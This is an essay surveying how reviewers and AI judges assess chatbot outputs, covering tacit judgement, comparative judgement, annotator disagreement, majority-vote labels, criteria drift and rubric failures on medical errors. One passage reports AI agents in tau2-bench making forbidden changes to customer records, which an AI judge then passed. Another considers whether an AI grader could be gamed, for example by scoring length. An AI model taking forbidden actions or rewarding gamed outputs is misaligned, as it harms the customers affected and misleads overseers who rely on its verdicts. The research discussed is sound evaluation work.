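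Wittgenstein discussed judging whether someone's expression of feeling is genuine, which is closer to what chatbot reviewers do. He thought some people are better at this than others, and that they learn it from experience and an occasional tip from a teacher. He said there are rules for such judgements, but "they do not form a system", and only experienced people can apply them correctly.

Suppose reviewers have to decide whether a chatbot's message to a bereaved user sounds sincere. A rubric could require the dead person's name and forbid clichés, but a message could meet both requirements and still read like a form letter. Reviewers would learn more from studying messages that trusted reviewers consider sincere or hollow, then practising on new ones. Wittgenstein wrote that when he taught someone by examples and practice, he communicated no less than he knew himself.

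### Exceptions without end

Other standards are easy to describe in any single case but hard to state in general. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. Someone who has borrowed a book normally has a reason to return it to the lender, but Dancy thinks that reason disappears if the borrower finds out that the lender stole it from a library. A reason can also reverse. If something looks red, that is usually a reason to think it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that swaps how red and blue things look, it is a reason to think the thing is blue.

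A review criterion such as asking for missing information before answering can reverse in the same way. If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child, a chatbot should first ask the child's age and weight. If the child is choking, asking questions first could be fatal. A user who has said twice that they want no more questions should generally get an answer, unless the chatbot still needs to ask about an allergy.

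The exceptions can be written into the rule, for example by saying that borrowers should return books to the rightful owner, but a particularist will expect the new rule to have exceptions too. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that the cases covered by a word such as "fair" share a pattern, because people learn the word from a limited number of examples and could hardly apply it to new cases otherwise. Someone could in principle describe that pattern, but the description might be extremely long, and a grader with 11 minutes per case could not use a list of 10,000 exceptions.

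How common each exception to a rule is matters more than whether the list of exceptions ends. Suppose a rule gives the wrong verdict in 10% of cases. If the list is endless, but the most common exception causes half of the errors, the next causes half of the rest, and so on, then writing down the first five reduces the error rate to 0.3%. If the errors come from 1,000 equally rare exceptions, writing down five only reduces it to 9.95%. Real systems can also remain useful while their rules keep growing in number. R1, Digital Equipment Corporation's expert system for configuring computers, grew from fewer than 800 rules in 1980 to more than 3,000 about four years later, partly because the company kept releasing new products.

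*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) describes two problems with fixing the criteria for marking students' work in advance. First, a piece of work may be outstanding as a whole without standing out on the separate criteria, or may score well on each and still be mediocre. Second, the marker may notice a strength or flaw that plainly matters but isn't on the list, and then has to ignore it or depart from the criteria that the students received. Adding it to next year's list won't prevent the problem, because next year's work may raise something else.

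Mazeika and colleagues stopped using rubrics for freelance work after running into the first problem. But a gap between the overall verdict and the criteria doesn't show which is wrong. In the biopsy study that Dawes described, the overall ratings were wrong. Sadler's examples are more convincing when the marker can name what the list missed, because other markers can then check whether it matters. A project could let reviewers depart from the rubric when they can name what it missed, and keep their reasons as precedents.

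### Questions without an agreed answer

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home. One answer focuses on what she owes him, and another on her own health and marriage. Two labellers with the same facts, training and examples could still rank these answers differently, because they disagree about how much adult children owe their parents. Interviewing them for longer would document the disagreement more fully, but it would not produce a criterion that both accept.

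A question can have an answer even when people disagree about it. Wittgenstein observed that people often disagree about whether someone's feelings are genuine, yet he thought that those with a better knowledge of others would generally make better predictions. Later events can therefore show that one observer was right about a person's feelings, but they wouldn't show which labeller was right about the care home. If that question needs a single answer, someone entitled to decide has to choose one, perhaps through a vote. The developer could also avoid a general answer by having the chatbot ask what matters most to the user.

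### Comparisons in place of criteria

If reviewers recognise quality better than they describe it, a project can collect their choices instead of descriptions. Schools already do this on a large scale, using a method called comparative judgement. As No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* explains, a judge looks at two pieces of writing and decides which is better overall, with no rubric categories to match. Many judges compare many pairs, and software combines their choices into one scale. No More Marking, a British company, has run such assessments for about ten years.

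A common way to build the scale is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each piece of work a score. If A has score *a* and B has score *b*, then:

P(A beats B) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. Then e^1.5 is about 4.48 and e^0.5 about 1.65, so a judge should choose A with probability 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same result. Developers use an equivalent formula to train reward models on labellers' rankings.

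In practice, the software estimates the scores from the judges' choices. Suppose judges compare condolence messages and prefer A to B in 15 of 20 comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, so the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. The judges prefer B to C in 12 of 20, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is about 0.41. The model then predicts odds of 4.5 to 1 for A against C, or an 82% chance that a judge prefers A, although nobody has compared the two. If judges who do compare them mostly prefer C, the three messages don't fit on a single scale, and the judges may be applying different standards to different pairs.

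The scores are relative, so they can't show whether even the best message is good enough to send. To find out, a project has to include some messages that trusted reviewers have already passed or failed.

Schools have reported high reliability for comparative judgement, and Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut note in *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements* that research in a range of educational settings supports this. San Verhavert and colleagues reviewed 49 comparative judgement exercises in 2019 and found that each piece of work needs about 10 to 14 comparisons to reach a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 to reach 0.90. The statistic they used estimates how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences between pieces of work. Some of the very high figures from earlier projects are doubtful because the software chose each new pair based on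 previous results. Tom Bramley showed in 2015 that this practice inflates the statistic, which could look respectable even when simulated judges chose at random.

The method can take a lot of judges' time because it needs so many comparisons. If each piece is compared 30 times, 1,000 pieces need 15,000 comparisons, since each comparison covers two pieces. If judges take half a minute over each pair of short essays, that is 125 hours of work. Professionals spent an hour or more on each comparison for *GDPval*, and at that rate the work would take over 15,000 hours.

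Comparisons also don't settle questions that lack an agreed answer. If 60 of 100 labellers strongly prefer one answer about the care home and 40 strongly prefer the other, the model gives the first a lead of 0.41. It would give the same lead if all 100 labellers found the two answers almost equally good and leaned slightly towards the first.

### What a model can learn from examples

A developer can automate a judgement that nobody knows how to describe. The economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the difficulty of programming a computer to do what people can't put into words. Machine learning gets around this difficulty because the developer supplies examples instead of instructions. Software learned to recognise faces, one of Polanyi's own examples, from labelled photographs, without anyone having to write down what makes a face familiar. Reward models learn from rankings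 in the same way. Polanyi described a limit on what people can explain, and apprentices have always learned from more than explanations.

No More Marking now uses AI models to make many of its comparisons. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) gives results from the first year. Wheadon runs the company and Christodoulou runs its education work. Two people agree about which of two pieces of creative writing is better around 85% of the time, and the AI agrees with people 82% to 83% of the time. When Christodoulou examined the large disagreements, most came from people who had pressed the wrong button or been misled by bad handwriting. She and Wheadon accept that they may never fully understand how the AI chooses.

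These are the company's own figures for a service it sells, and agreement on pairs depends on how many of the pairs are easy. AI has done less well on harder tests. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a trial in which three leading AI systems, including the newest versions of Claude and ChatGPT as of April 2026, graded more than 750 undergraduate essays. They gave the same class of degree as the human markers only about half the time and often misjudged the best and worst essays. The two results are hard to compare, because guessing would match a human choice between two essays half the time but would match a human choice among several degree classes less often. Still, the weakness at the extremes fits Christodoulou and Wheadon's admission that their AI struggles with responses unlike its training data, since a brilliant essay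 is often unlike the others.

Even when a model learns the standard well, people can no longer check the reasons for a score. In the sodium bicarbonate example, anyone reading the rubric could see that the penalty for a dangerous dose was too small. A score built from comparisons has no rubric line to inspect. Christodoulou and Wheadon raise the extreme possibility that an AI judge might only be measuring the length of essays. High agreement with people wouldn't rule this out if better essays also tend to be longer, so testers would need pairs where the shorter essay is better. Christodoulou has tried to think of ways to earn an undeserved top mark and has not found one. The company also has people make 10% of the judgements, so that a person sees every piece of writing twice. This could reveal that the AI has gone wrong, but not why.

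Opaque judgements are also harder for the people being judged to contest. Tes, a British magazine for teachers, objects that opaque AI marking makes it unclear how a student could contest a mark. It also mentions a scoring algorithm that appeared to treat racial and ethnic groups differently. An AI company whose product failed an audit would face the same difficulty if the verdict came from a model trained on auditors' past choices. The company could ask for a second comparison, but it couldn't argue that the auditor had misread a requirement.

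Christodoulou has considered the reply that human markers are black boxes too. The reply has some merit, since the surgeons couldn't fully explain their own procedures. Human reviewers and AI models can both explain a verdict when asked, but their explanations may not match what decided it. Testers can check this by changing only the feature that the explanation mentions and seeing whether the verdict changes.

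Giving a reason also commits a reviewer to applying it consistently, which merely choosing between pairs of answers does not. A reviewer who fails one answer because it lacks a warning has to fail the next answer that lacks one or explain the difference.

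## Whether disagreement between reviewers is error or information

People who favour rubrics or calibration mostly treat disagreement between reviewers as noise. In rater training, anyone who departs from the target score counts as inaccurate. Other researchers treat a split verdict as a finding, because it may mean that the instructions are unclear or that people hold different values. Who is right depends partly on what caused the split, which is rarely clear from the labels alone. Two dissenters out of five may have been tired, or they may have had an objection that the other three would reject after a long argument. Who is right also depends on what the labels are for. In Coyne's terms, designers who only want an extension of their own judgement can treat every departure from it as a mistake.

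### Three causes and three remedies

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of disagreement about whether an AI output is safe. In an operational failure, a reviewer misunderstands the task or carries it out wrongly. Policy ambiguity means the policy's wording allows more than one reading. For example, a ban on offensive language doesn't settle whether a chatbot may quote such language in a lesson. Value pluralism means reviewers hold different views about what is harmful.

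The study looked for all three in DICES, a dataset that Lora Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023. It contains 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot, each rated for safety by 123 people. The dataset includes every rating, along with the rater's gender, age group, education and ethnicity. It also includes a gold label from safety experts.

Raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. This is an operational failure that better training or a clearer task screen can fix without changing the definition of harm.

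Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. These responses have gold labels of "safe", but the policy was unclear about whether changing the subject was good enough. Someone has to decide this and write a clearer rule, because more training on the old policy would only teach raters to guess what the experts wanted.

Oesterling and colleagues illustrate value pluralism with a user who argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot talked warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered the response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. If both groups understood the task, resolving their disagreement means deciding whose values should count.

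But the flat-Earth case is also about a chatbot that changes the subject. Disagreement over this behaviour counts as ambiguity when individual raters differ from the experts, and as pluralism when age groups differ from each other. Oesterling and colleagues accept that the boundary between the two is blurry, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. A company that writes "changing the subject is acceptable" clarifies the rule but also settles a dispute over values. Agreement would probably rise afterwards, but readers couldn't tell from the figures that the company had chosen one side.

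Some cases fit none of the three causes. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) includes interview questions for researchers about labels that seemed impossible, as well as ones that seemed ambiguous or subjective. A reviewer judging whether a chatbot recommended a safe dose, without knowing the patient's weight, needs the weight more than a clearer rule.

### Working out a reviewer's rule from past verdicts

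The obvious way to find the cause is to ask reviewers for their reasons, but this takes time, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues therefore inferred each rater's rule from the verdicts, much as judgemental bootstrapping does, in four steps:

1. An AI model helps compile a list of features that might matter, such as a false claim presented as true or a chatbot that changes the subject.
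2. An AI model marks which features appear in each conversation.
3. Software finds a short set of rules that reproduces one rater's verdicts, such as "unsafe if A and B both appear, or if C appears".
4. The researchers compare these rules with rules fitted to the experts' gold labels. A rule that only the rater's set contains shows where the two part ways.

The method was first tested on AI annotators, where the answer could be checked. One copy of a model was told to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules recovered the difference. Across five AI annotators and two datasets, the fitted models correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of verdicts on new examples. On one of the datasets, however, the type of rule later used for the human raters identified only 48% to 62% of the outputs that the AI annotators had called unsafe. A rule fitted to a person's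 verdicts is therefore worth investigating, but it is weak evidence of what the person was thinking.

It also can't explain why a rater objects. In one DICES conversation, the chatbot recommended tea for a cough. College-educated raters marked this unsafe, and raters with a high school education or less marked it safe. The two groups may have had different values, different ideas of what counts as medical advice, or different knowledge about coughs. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that a rater's demographic group causes the verdict.

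Earlier work on DICES by Christopher Homan and colleagues (2023) used raters' demographics to predict their ratings. Oesterling and colleagues instead looked at which features of a conversation each group reacted to. They found that most groups had rules for objecting to responses that the overall majority called safe, and they suggest adding these rules to the majority's so that a safety policy covers whatever any group considers harmful. But the method only finds rules for calling a response unsafe, so each added rule can only make the policy stricter. One group's objection therefore overrides the groups that found the response acceptable or useful. This may be reasonable for serious harms, but it is a decision about whose values count.

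### How much disagreement survives better instructions

If unclear instructions caused most disagreement, revising them should remove most of it. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how much disagreement remained after a revision. The study used seven labelling tasks based on real commercial guidelines. Ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 items per task and asked about anything unclear. The researchers answered their questions and revised the guidelines. Five of the ten then labelled each of 1,500 items per task without seeing one another's answers.

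Four of the tasks show how much the results varied. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two reviewers.

| Task | Categories | Fleiss' kappa | Items on which at least four of five agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting payments by type | 31 | 0.84 | 86.1% |
| Judging whether an image matches a text | 3 | 0.56 | 89.9% |
| Sorting social media texts | 15 | 0.45 | 44.8% |
| Deciding whether a medical text raises a privacy issue | 2 | 0.39 | 80.1% |

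The annotators usually agreed on the privacy task, but it has the lowest kappa because chance agreement is high with only two categories. The social media task is a clearer case of real disagreement. Its guidelines were by far the longest, at about 27,500 characters, but its texts were also long and hard to classify. All these figures come from after the revision, so they can't show how much disagreement it removed.

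Ke and colleagues argue that the remaining splits reflect difficult cases more than unclear guidelines, because all five annotators chose different labels on only about 1% of items. This argument is weak. Three of the seven tasks had only two or three categories, so five people couldn't all choose different labels. And if the guidelines let two categories overlap, annotators will split between those two rather than choose five different labels.

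The paper's example of a hard case is a payment to the Leisure Tea House. Three annotators filed it under food and dining, which covers beverages, and two under culture and leisure, which covers venues such as bars and card rooms. The split reflects policy ambiguity that remained after the revision. One more line in the guidelines, saying that tea houses count as dining, would settle every such payment, and it is hard to imagine anyone objecting on principle. Ke and colleagues instead see the ambiguity as inherent in a business that fits both categories.

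*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports reviewer agreement before and after a change to the guideline. The study used tau2-bench, a test in which AI agents handle customer requests for an airline or a shop under a written policy. Im and a colleague from the same company independently judged 120 conversations on three questions: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the customer's records or leave them alone.

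The two reviewers agreed least about policy compliance. Following a procedure fixed in advance, they met once and amended the guideline so that compliance depended on how things stood at the end of the conversation. An agent that broke the policy and then corrected itself would now pass. Both reviewers then judged compliance one more time. The chance-agreement figures below are calculated from the agreement and kappa that Im reports.

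| Policy compliance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 65.0% | 74.2% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 49% | 63% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.317 | 0.306 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.315 | 0.595 |

The number of disagreements fell from 42 to 31, but kappa barely changed, because both people passed more conversations under the new rule and chance agreement rose. AC1, which is less distorted when most verdicts are the same, almost doubled, so whether the amendment looks successful depends on which statistic is reported. The amendment also made the requirement easier to satisfy, as some of the rewritten rules for AI interpreters did. And because the two people applied the new rule while reviewing the conversations a second time, some verdicts may have changed only because they looked again.

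Im and the colleague then discussed every remaining disagreement, 80 verdicts in 62 conversations, and recorded a reason for each decision. This led them to add a rule that if a customer fully confirms a change but leaves before the agent makes it, the agent has still failed to do something it should have done. The rule affected seven conversations.

Im also kept the original verdicts, not only the final labels, and so could test whether the discussion had driven the study's results. Leaving out every verdict settled by discussion didn't change the main conclusions about how well four automatic scoring methods matched human judgement. But it did change the order of the methods on policy compliance, so Im makes no claim about which is best at judging it.

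People who label data for self-driving cars describe limits to revising guidelines. One interviewee in *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) said that trying to pin down unusual cases uncovers more exceptions. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an expert recalled guidelines that never strictly defined which pedestrians were "relevant", so labellers interpreted the word differently. Another argued that labellers shouldn't have to read 140 pages. Labellers disagree when guidelines have so little detail that they have to guess, or so much that they skim.

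### What a majority vote removes

Many projects give each item to several reviewers and keep the majority verdict. Suppose five reviewers judge four chatbot responses, and a developer uses their verdicts to train a model that estimates the probability that a response is unsafe.

| Response | Votes for "unsafe" | Majority label | Target from the majority label | Target from all five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
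| Gives instructions for making a bomb | 5 of 5 | Unsafe | 100% | 100% |
| Changes the subject after a racist remark | 3 of 5 | Unsafe | 100% | 60% |
| Asks a follow-up question about the remark | 2 of 5 | Safe | 0% | 40% |
| Gives a recipe for soup | 0 of 5 | Safe | 0% | 0% |

The targets follow from the usual way of penalising a model's errors. If the model gives the second response a probability *p* of being unsafe, its average penalty over the five votes is:

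penalty = −(0.6 ln *p* + 0.4 ln(1 − *p*))

When the label records the 60/40 split between reviewers, the penalty is smallest if *p*, the probability the model gives to the majority's answer, is 0.6. With the majority label, the penalty is −ln *p*, which keeps falling until *p* reaches 1. Training therefore pushes the model to be as certain about the change of subject as about the bomb. The majority label leaves out the fact that two in five reviewers disagreed, so the model has no basis for sending similar responses to a person for a second opinion.

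In practice, a model learns from similar examples together. If near-identical responses sometimes get three of five votes for "unsafe" and sometimes two, their majority labels will conflict, and the model's predictions will reflect some of the reviewers' disagreement. But if a smaller group consistently holds a different view and is outvoted every time, the labels will all agree and the predictions will reflect none of it.

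The label also depends heavily on who is on the panel. If 60% of labellers would call a response unsafe, a random panel of five has only a 68% chance of producing a majority for "unsafe". Nearly a third of panels would give the opposite label, and the model would learn that label with equal certainty. Five votes are too few to measure the split reliably. Even if 90% of labellers would say "unsafe", about 7% of panels would divide 3–2.

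In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training on majority labels. One of their datasets, ChaosNLI, has 100 human judgements per item on how two sentences are related, such as whether one follows from the other. They trained the same small language model in different ways and measured the distance between its predicted probabilities and the spread of human answers, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

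| Training | Distance from the human spread | Accuracy on the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Full spread of answers | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| Full spread, with more weight on contested items | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Training on majority labels made the model better at picking the most common answer but worse at representing how people differed. Training on the full spread of labels improved both on this task. The benefit was much smaller for recognising emotions in podcast recordings, where the best method's distance from the human spread was 0.544, compared with 0.580 for majority labels. Majority labels also improved on the untrained model there, so they don't always make a model worse at representing how people differ.

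Closely matching the spread of human labels isn't always desirable. If two of five labellers misread the task or click carelessly, a model trained on all five votes learns to reproduce their errors 40% of the time. Wu and colleagues treat ambiguity between annotators as information, which makes sense when sentences have several plausible readings. For a medication dose, it would be safer to find out why people disagreed before training a model to copy them.

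Majority votes can also make a published statistic look more solid than it is. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, had AI agents write reports in the role of a parliamentary committee chair. Three annotators then checked whether a sample of the reports kept the limits that witnesses had placed on their evidence, such as a small sample size. By majority vote, 47% of the claims cited in the reports had lost all their stated limits, but the individual annotators' figures ranged from 14% to 85%. Xie and colleagues therefore use the figure to compare models under one reading of the label and don't treat it as an absolute rate.

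Older gold labels hide similar disagreements. *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015) re-examined a collection of medical statements that included a link between terms only if at least two of three experts had marked it. One sentence linked "anticoagulant" and "heparin" together to a disease, and the guidelines hadn't said whether to link "anticoagulant" to the disease on its own. Anyone using the finished collection would see only the result of the vote. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) gives its lowest grade to datasets whose quality control goes no further than combining several people's labels.

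Publishing the vote counts would help, but projects also need to record who voted which way, because identical counts can have different causes. Suppose the vote on each of 100 responses splits 3–2. Carelessness is a plausible explanation if the two dissenters are different people each time, but if they are always the same two, they probably have a different standard or understand the task differently.

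### Asking the same reviewers twice

A more direct test is to give reviewers some of the same cases again a few weeks later, mixed in with new ones and without their earlier answers. If reviewers contradict their own earlier verdicts as often as they contradict each other's, the disagreement is mostly noise, but if they repeat their verdicts and still differ from their colleagues, it is stable.

A simple model turns this into an estimate. Assume that each reviewer has a settled verdict on every case and sometimes departs from it by accident, equally often on all cases. Let *s* be how often reviewers agree with themselves and *a* how often two reviewers agree with each other. The share of cases on which their settled verdicts differ is then:

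stable difference = (*s* − *a*) / (2*s* − 1)

Im and the colleague agreed on policy compliance in 74.2% of conversations after the amendment. If they each judged the same conversations again under the same rule and matched their own earlier verdicts 74.2% of the time, slips could explain all of the disagreement. If they matched their own verdicts 95% of the time, the verdicts they would give without slips would differ on about 23% of conversations (0.208 / 0.9), and more practice at avoiding slips would do little to raise agreement.

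The assumptions are generous, because people make more mistakes on hard cases, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labellers have no settled verdict at all. Reviewers may also remember their earlier answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

Consistency isn't evidence that a reviewer is right, because a person who has misread the task can still be very consistent. In Im's study, an AI judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. It also passed all 11 conversations in which human reviewers had found that the agent made a forbidden change to a customer's records.

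Once a repeat review has shown that a difference is stable, the project team has to find its cause. The team can explain the task again and see whether the dissenters change their verdicts, which would suggest a misreading. It can then ask every reviewer two questions about each contested case: what the written rule requires, and what they think the verdict should be. If reviewers disagree about what the rule requires, the rule needs revising. If they agree on that but disagree about what the verdict should be, a clearer rule won't change their minds.

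## How much of an expert's verdict a rubric captures

Two reviewers can agree completely on what a rubric requires and still give a score that the expert who wrote it would reject. The expert may have left out something important, or the reviewers may have accepted an explanation that the expert would have found empty. People who favour rubrics therefore need to show that scores from written criteria come close to the expert's own verdict after reading the work. This is difficult partly because experts often don't know all their criteria until they start grading.

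### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners spend up to 40 minutes each building automatic checks for an AI model's work. The model had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. A tool suggested criteria, which the participants edited. They then marked outputs good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that matched their marks.

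The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them had required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns. One participant admitted marking some outputs as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks.

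Participants could also mean different things by the same criterion. Everyone wanted a rule against hashtags, but one participant meant that the model should ignore #Nike altogether, while another only wanted it to drop the symbol and write "Nike". The tool gave both a check for the symbol, which suited only the second.

Some of this drift is learning, as when a grader adds a criterion after finding a fault that nobody had foreseen. Relaxing a criterion from "all" to "most" is harder to assess, because the first version may have been too strict or the graders may have got used to the model's mistakes.

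Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on which outputs the participants happened to see. The researchers compare this to courts, where new cases keep raising new questions. They may be right, but nobody in the study graded for long enough to test this.

### Learning from outputs or copying them

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) later found the same drift in criteria. Ten experts, ten lay people and five AI models wrote criteria for answers about nutrition or mathematics teaching. They wrote a first set after reading only the request. In one request, a woman with Crohn's disease asked for dietary advice. They then read three AI answers and revised their criteria or added new ones.

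Some of the criteria the dietitians added after seeing the answers corrected those answers. One dietitian ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. But many of the new criteria described features the answers already had, such as bulleted lists or an encouraging tone. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before seeing any answers, and wrote 4.2 on average afterwards. They wrote 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions before seeing the answers, and 0.6 afterwards.

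Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or overfitting, where the criteria suit the answers the experts saw better than good answers in general. The study didn't test which it is. That would require scoring new answers with both sets of criteria and comparing the results with experts' verdicts.

Research at Microsoft comes closer, although AI models wrote the rubrics. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a column of totals added to a sales spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas, so the totals update when the sales figures change, while another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers. A rubric written from the request alone may only check that the totals are correct, and so give both attempts the same score. Someone who compares the attempts can see that the rubric should also check whether the totals update.

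Rubrics written from the request and the original spreadsheet passed 42.6% of 312 wrong outputs. Rubrics from a longer process, which included checking them against an attempted solution, passed 29.5%. Most of that improvement probably didn't come from the attempted solutions, because the longer process also used the correct spreadsheet, and repairing rubrics based on a single attempt didn't change the grading.

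Comparing attempts by three families of AI model did more, changing 29 of 259 rubrics. On 27 tasks with changed rubrics, the share of required fixes that the rubrics covered rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. AI reviewers audited 19 of the changes and judged that 11 made the rubric better and four made it worse. Some of the changed rubrics accepted a mistake that all three models had made, which is the overfitting that Szymanski and colleagues feared. A project that revises its criteria after seeing outputs should therefore use varied outputs, then test the new criteria on outputs not used in the revision.

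### Scientists who wrote their criteria first

If drift were severe, criteria written in advance would miss much of what experts later object to. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and stated the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. An AI model turned these conditions into instructions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. AI agents then did the research and wrote the papers, which an AI judge scored.

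Each original paper's author also read three of the AI-written follow-ups without knowing which agent had written which. The author said whether each one had achieved its goal, what major weaknesses a journal reviewer would raise, and whether it came near the quality or impact of the original. The researchers split the replies into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubric covered each one. If it did, they checked whether the AI judge had reached the same verdict as the author.

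Averaged paper by paper, the rubrics covered 97% of the major weaknesses, and the judge agreed with the scientist on 80% of those. For quality and impact, the figures were 89% and 69%. Counting all the criticisms together lowers three of these four figures, but raises agreement on major weaknesses to 83%:

| What the scientist was assessing | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Covered, with the same verdict |
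|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved its goal | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The scientists had foreseen nearly all the major weaknesses, which is a good result for written criteria. But the rubric and judge together reproduced fewer than half of the criticisms about quality and impact. The rubrics also missed the most on the papers that the scientists had the most to say about.

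One scientist complained that the papers didn't tell a story or guide the reader through the findings, which no criterion addressed. Another objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. Two criteria did cover how well the paper engaged with the literature, and the AI judge passed both because the paper compared its method with several others. The scientist didn't dispute that the paper made these comparisons, but thought they failed to explain why the method took the form it did. Adding a criterion would help with the first complaint, but the second needs a judge who can tell whether an argument works.

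The perfect agreement about goals is less impressive than it looks, because none of the 135 papers in the full study met all the scientists' conditions, and it is easier to agree that a paper has failed when it falls far short. The study also started from the scientists' criticisms, so it doesn't measure how often the judge found faults that the scientists would have dismissed.

### What happens when researchers plant an error

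Experts can only criticise what they notice, so their criticisms are an incomplete list of a work's faults. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, avoided this problem by planting the faults themselves. They had an AI model insert one error into each of a set of AI answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical tests, leaving the rest of each answer unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. An AI judge then scored the original and altered versions of each answer against the test's own rubric.

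Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they thought the error would change the patient's diagnosis or care. Yet on all three tests, the most common result was that both answers got the same score.

Farrow and colleagues summarise the results by giving each pair 1 if the original answer scores higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the altered answer scores higher. An average of 0.5 means the scores don't separate good answers from damaged ones. HealthBench had the highest average, 0.599. If half its pairs were ties, for example, the original would have scored higher in about 35% of all pairs and lower in about 15%.

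On HealthBench, the original won a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 types of error. Clinicians strongly agreed that wrong doses and thresholds, such as an incorrect blood pressure target, could affect a patient's care, but these were among the errors the scores reflected least. The judge may have missed some errors that the rubric covered, but two other AI judges also produced more ties than wins or losses, so the choice of judge can't explain the whole result.

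Planted errors may differ from the errors AI models make on their own. If models mostly make mistakes that physicians expect, rubrics will catch more of them than this experiment suggests, but a test of medical safety also has to cover rare mistakes.

### One medical answer, scored both ways

Farrow and colleagues found that more specific criteria helped. Criteria written for a particular question scored 0.61, against 0.54 for generic ones used across many questions. But a specific criterion helped only if it named the fact the error had altered. Generic criteria covered more kinds of error, but their results depended more on which AI model did the grading.

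An example shows why it is hard to get both advantages. A parent asks whether a breastfed newborn needs vitamin D. The correct answer recommends 400 international units (IU) a day. A second answer is identical except that the dose is 40,000 IU, a hundred times too much. A third gives the right dose but suggests mixing the drops with honey, which can cause botulism in babies.

A physician writing a specific rubric might award four points for recommending a vitamin D supplement and two points each for explaining that breast milk contains little vitamin D, saying when to start the supplement, and telling parents of premature babies to ask a doctor. A general rubric might instead award six points for accurate and safe advice and four for a clear and complete answer.

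| Rubric | Correct answer | 40,000 IU | Drops in honey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Specific, plus 5 points for the right dose | 15/15 | 10/15 | 15/15 |
| General, and the grader knows infant medicine | 10/10 | 4/10 | 4/10 |
| General, and the grader doesn't | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |

A grader with no medical training could use the extra criterion to catch the overdose, but not the honey. The physician could add a criterion for honey too, but another answer might recommend drops meant for adults, which neither criterion would catch. A grader who already knows about doses and honey can catch both original mistakes with the general criterion. But that grader could probably have rejected both answers without a rubric, so the general criterion leaves the judgement to the person it was meant to guide.

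A project can use specific criteria for the faults it expects and a general one that lets a reviewer fail an answer for any other serious error they can name. This still requires at least one reviewer who can recognise an error that isn't on the list.

Farrow and colleagues tried two ways to do without that reviewer. They first added criteria describing the planted types of error. The AI judge then caught 90.6% of the invented evidence and 61.8% of the wrong treatments, but it also flagged genuine studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. This method also requires someone to know in advance which kinds of error to look for.

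They then had an AI system search for evidence on each claim in 380 pairs that had tied. It flagged the planted error about 78% of the time, including many wrong doses. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong. A clinic that used this method would still need someone with medical knowledge to check the flags.

### Who chooses the criteria

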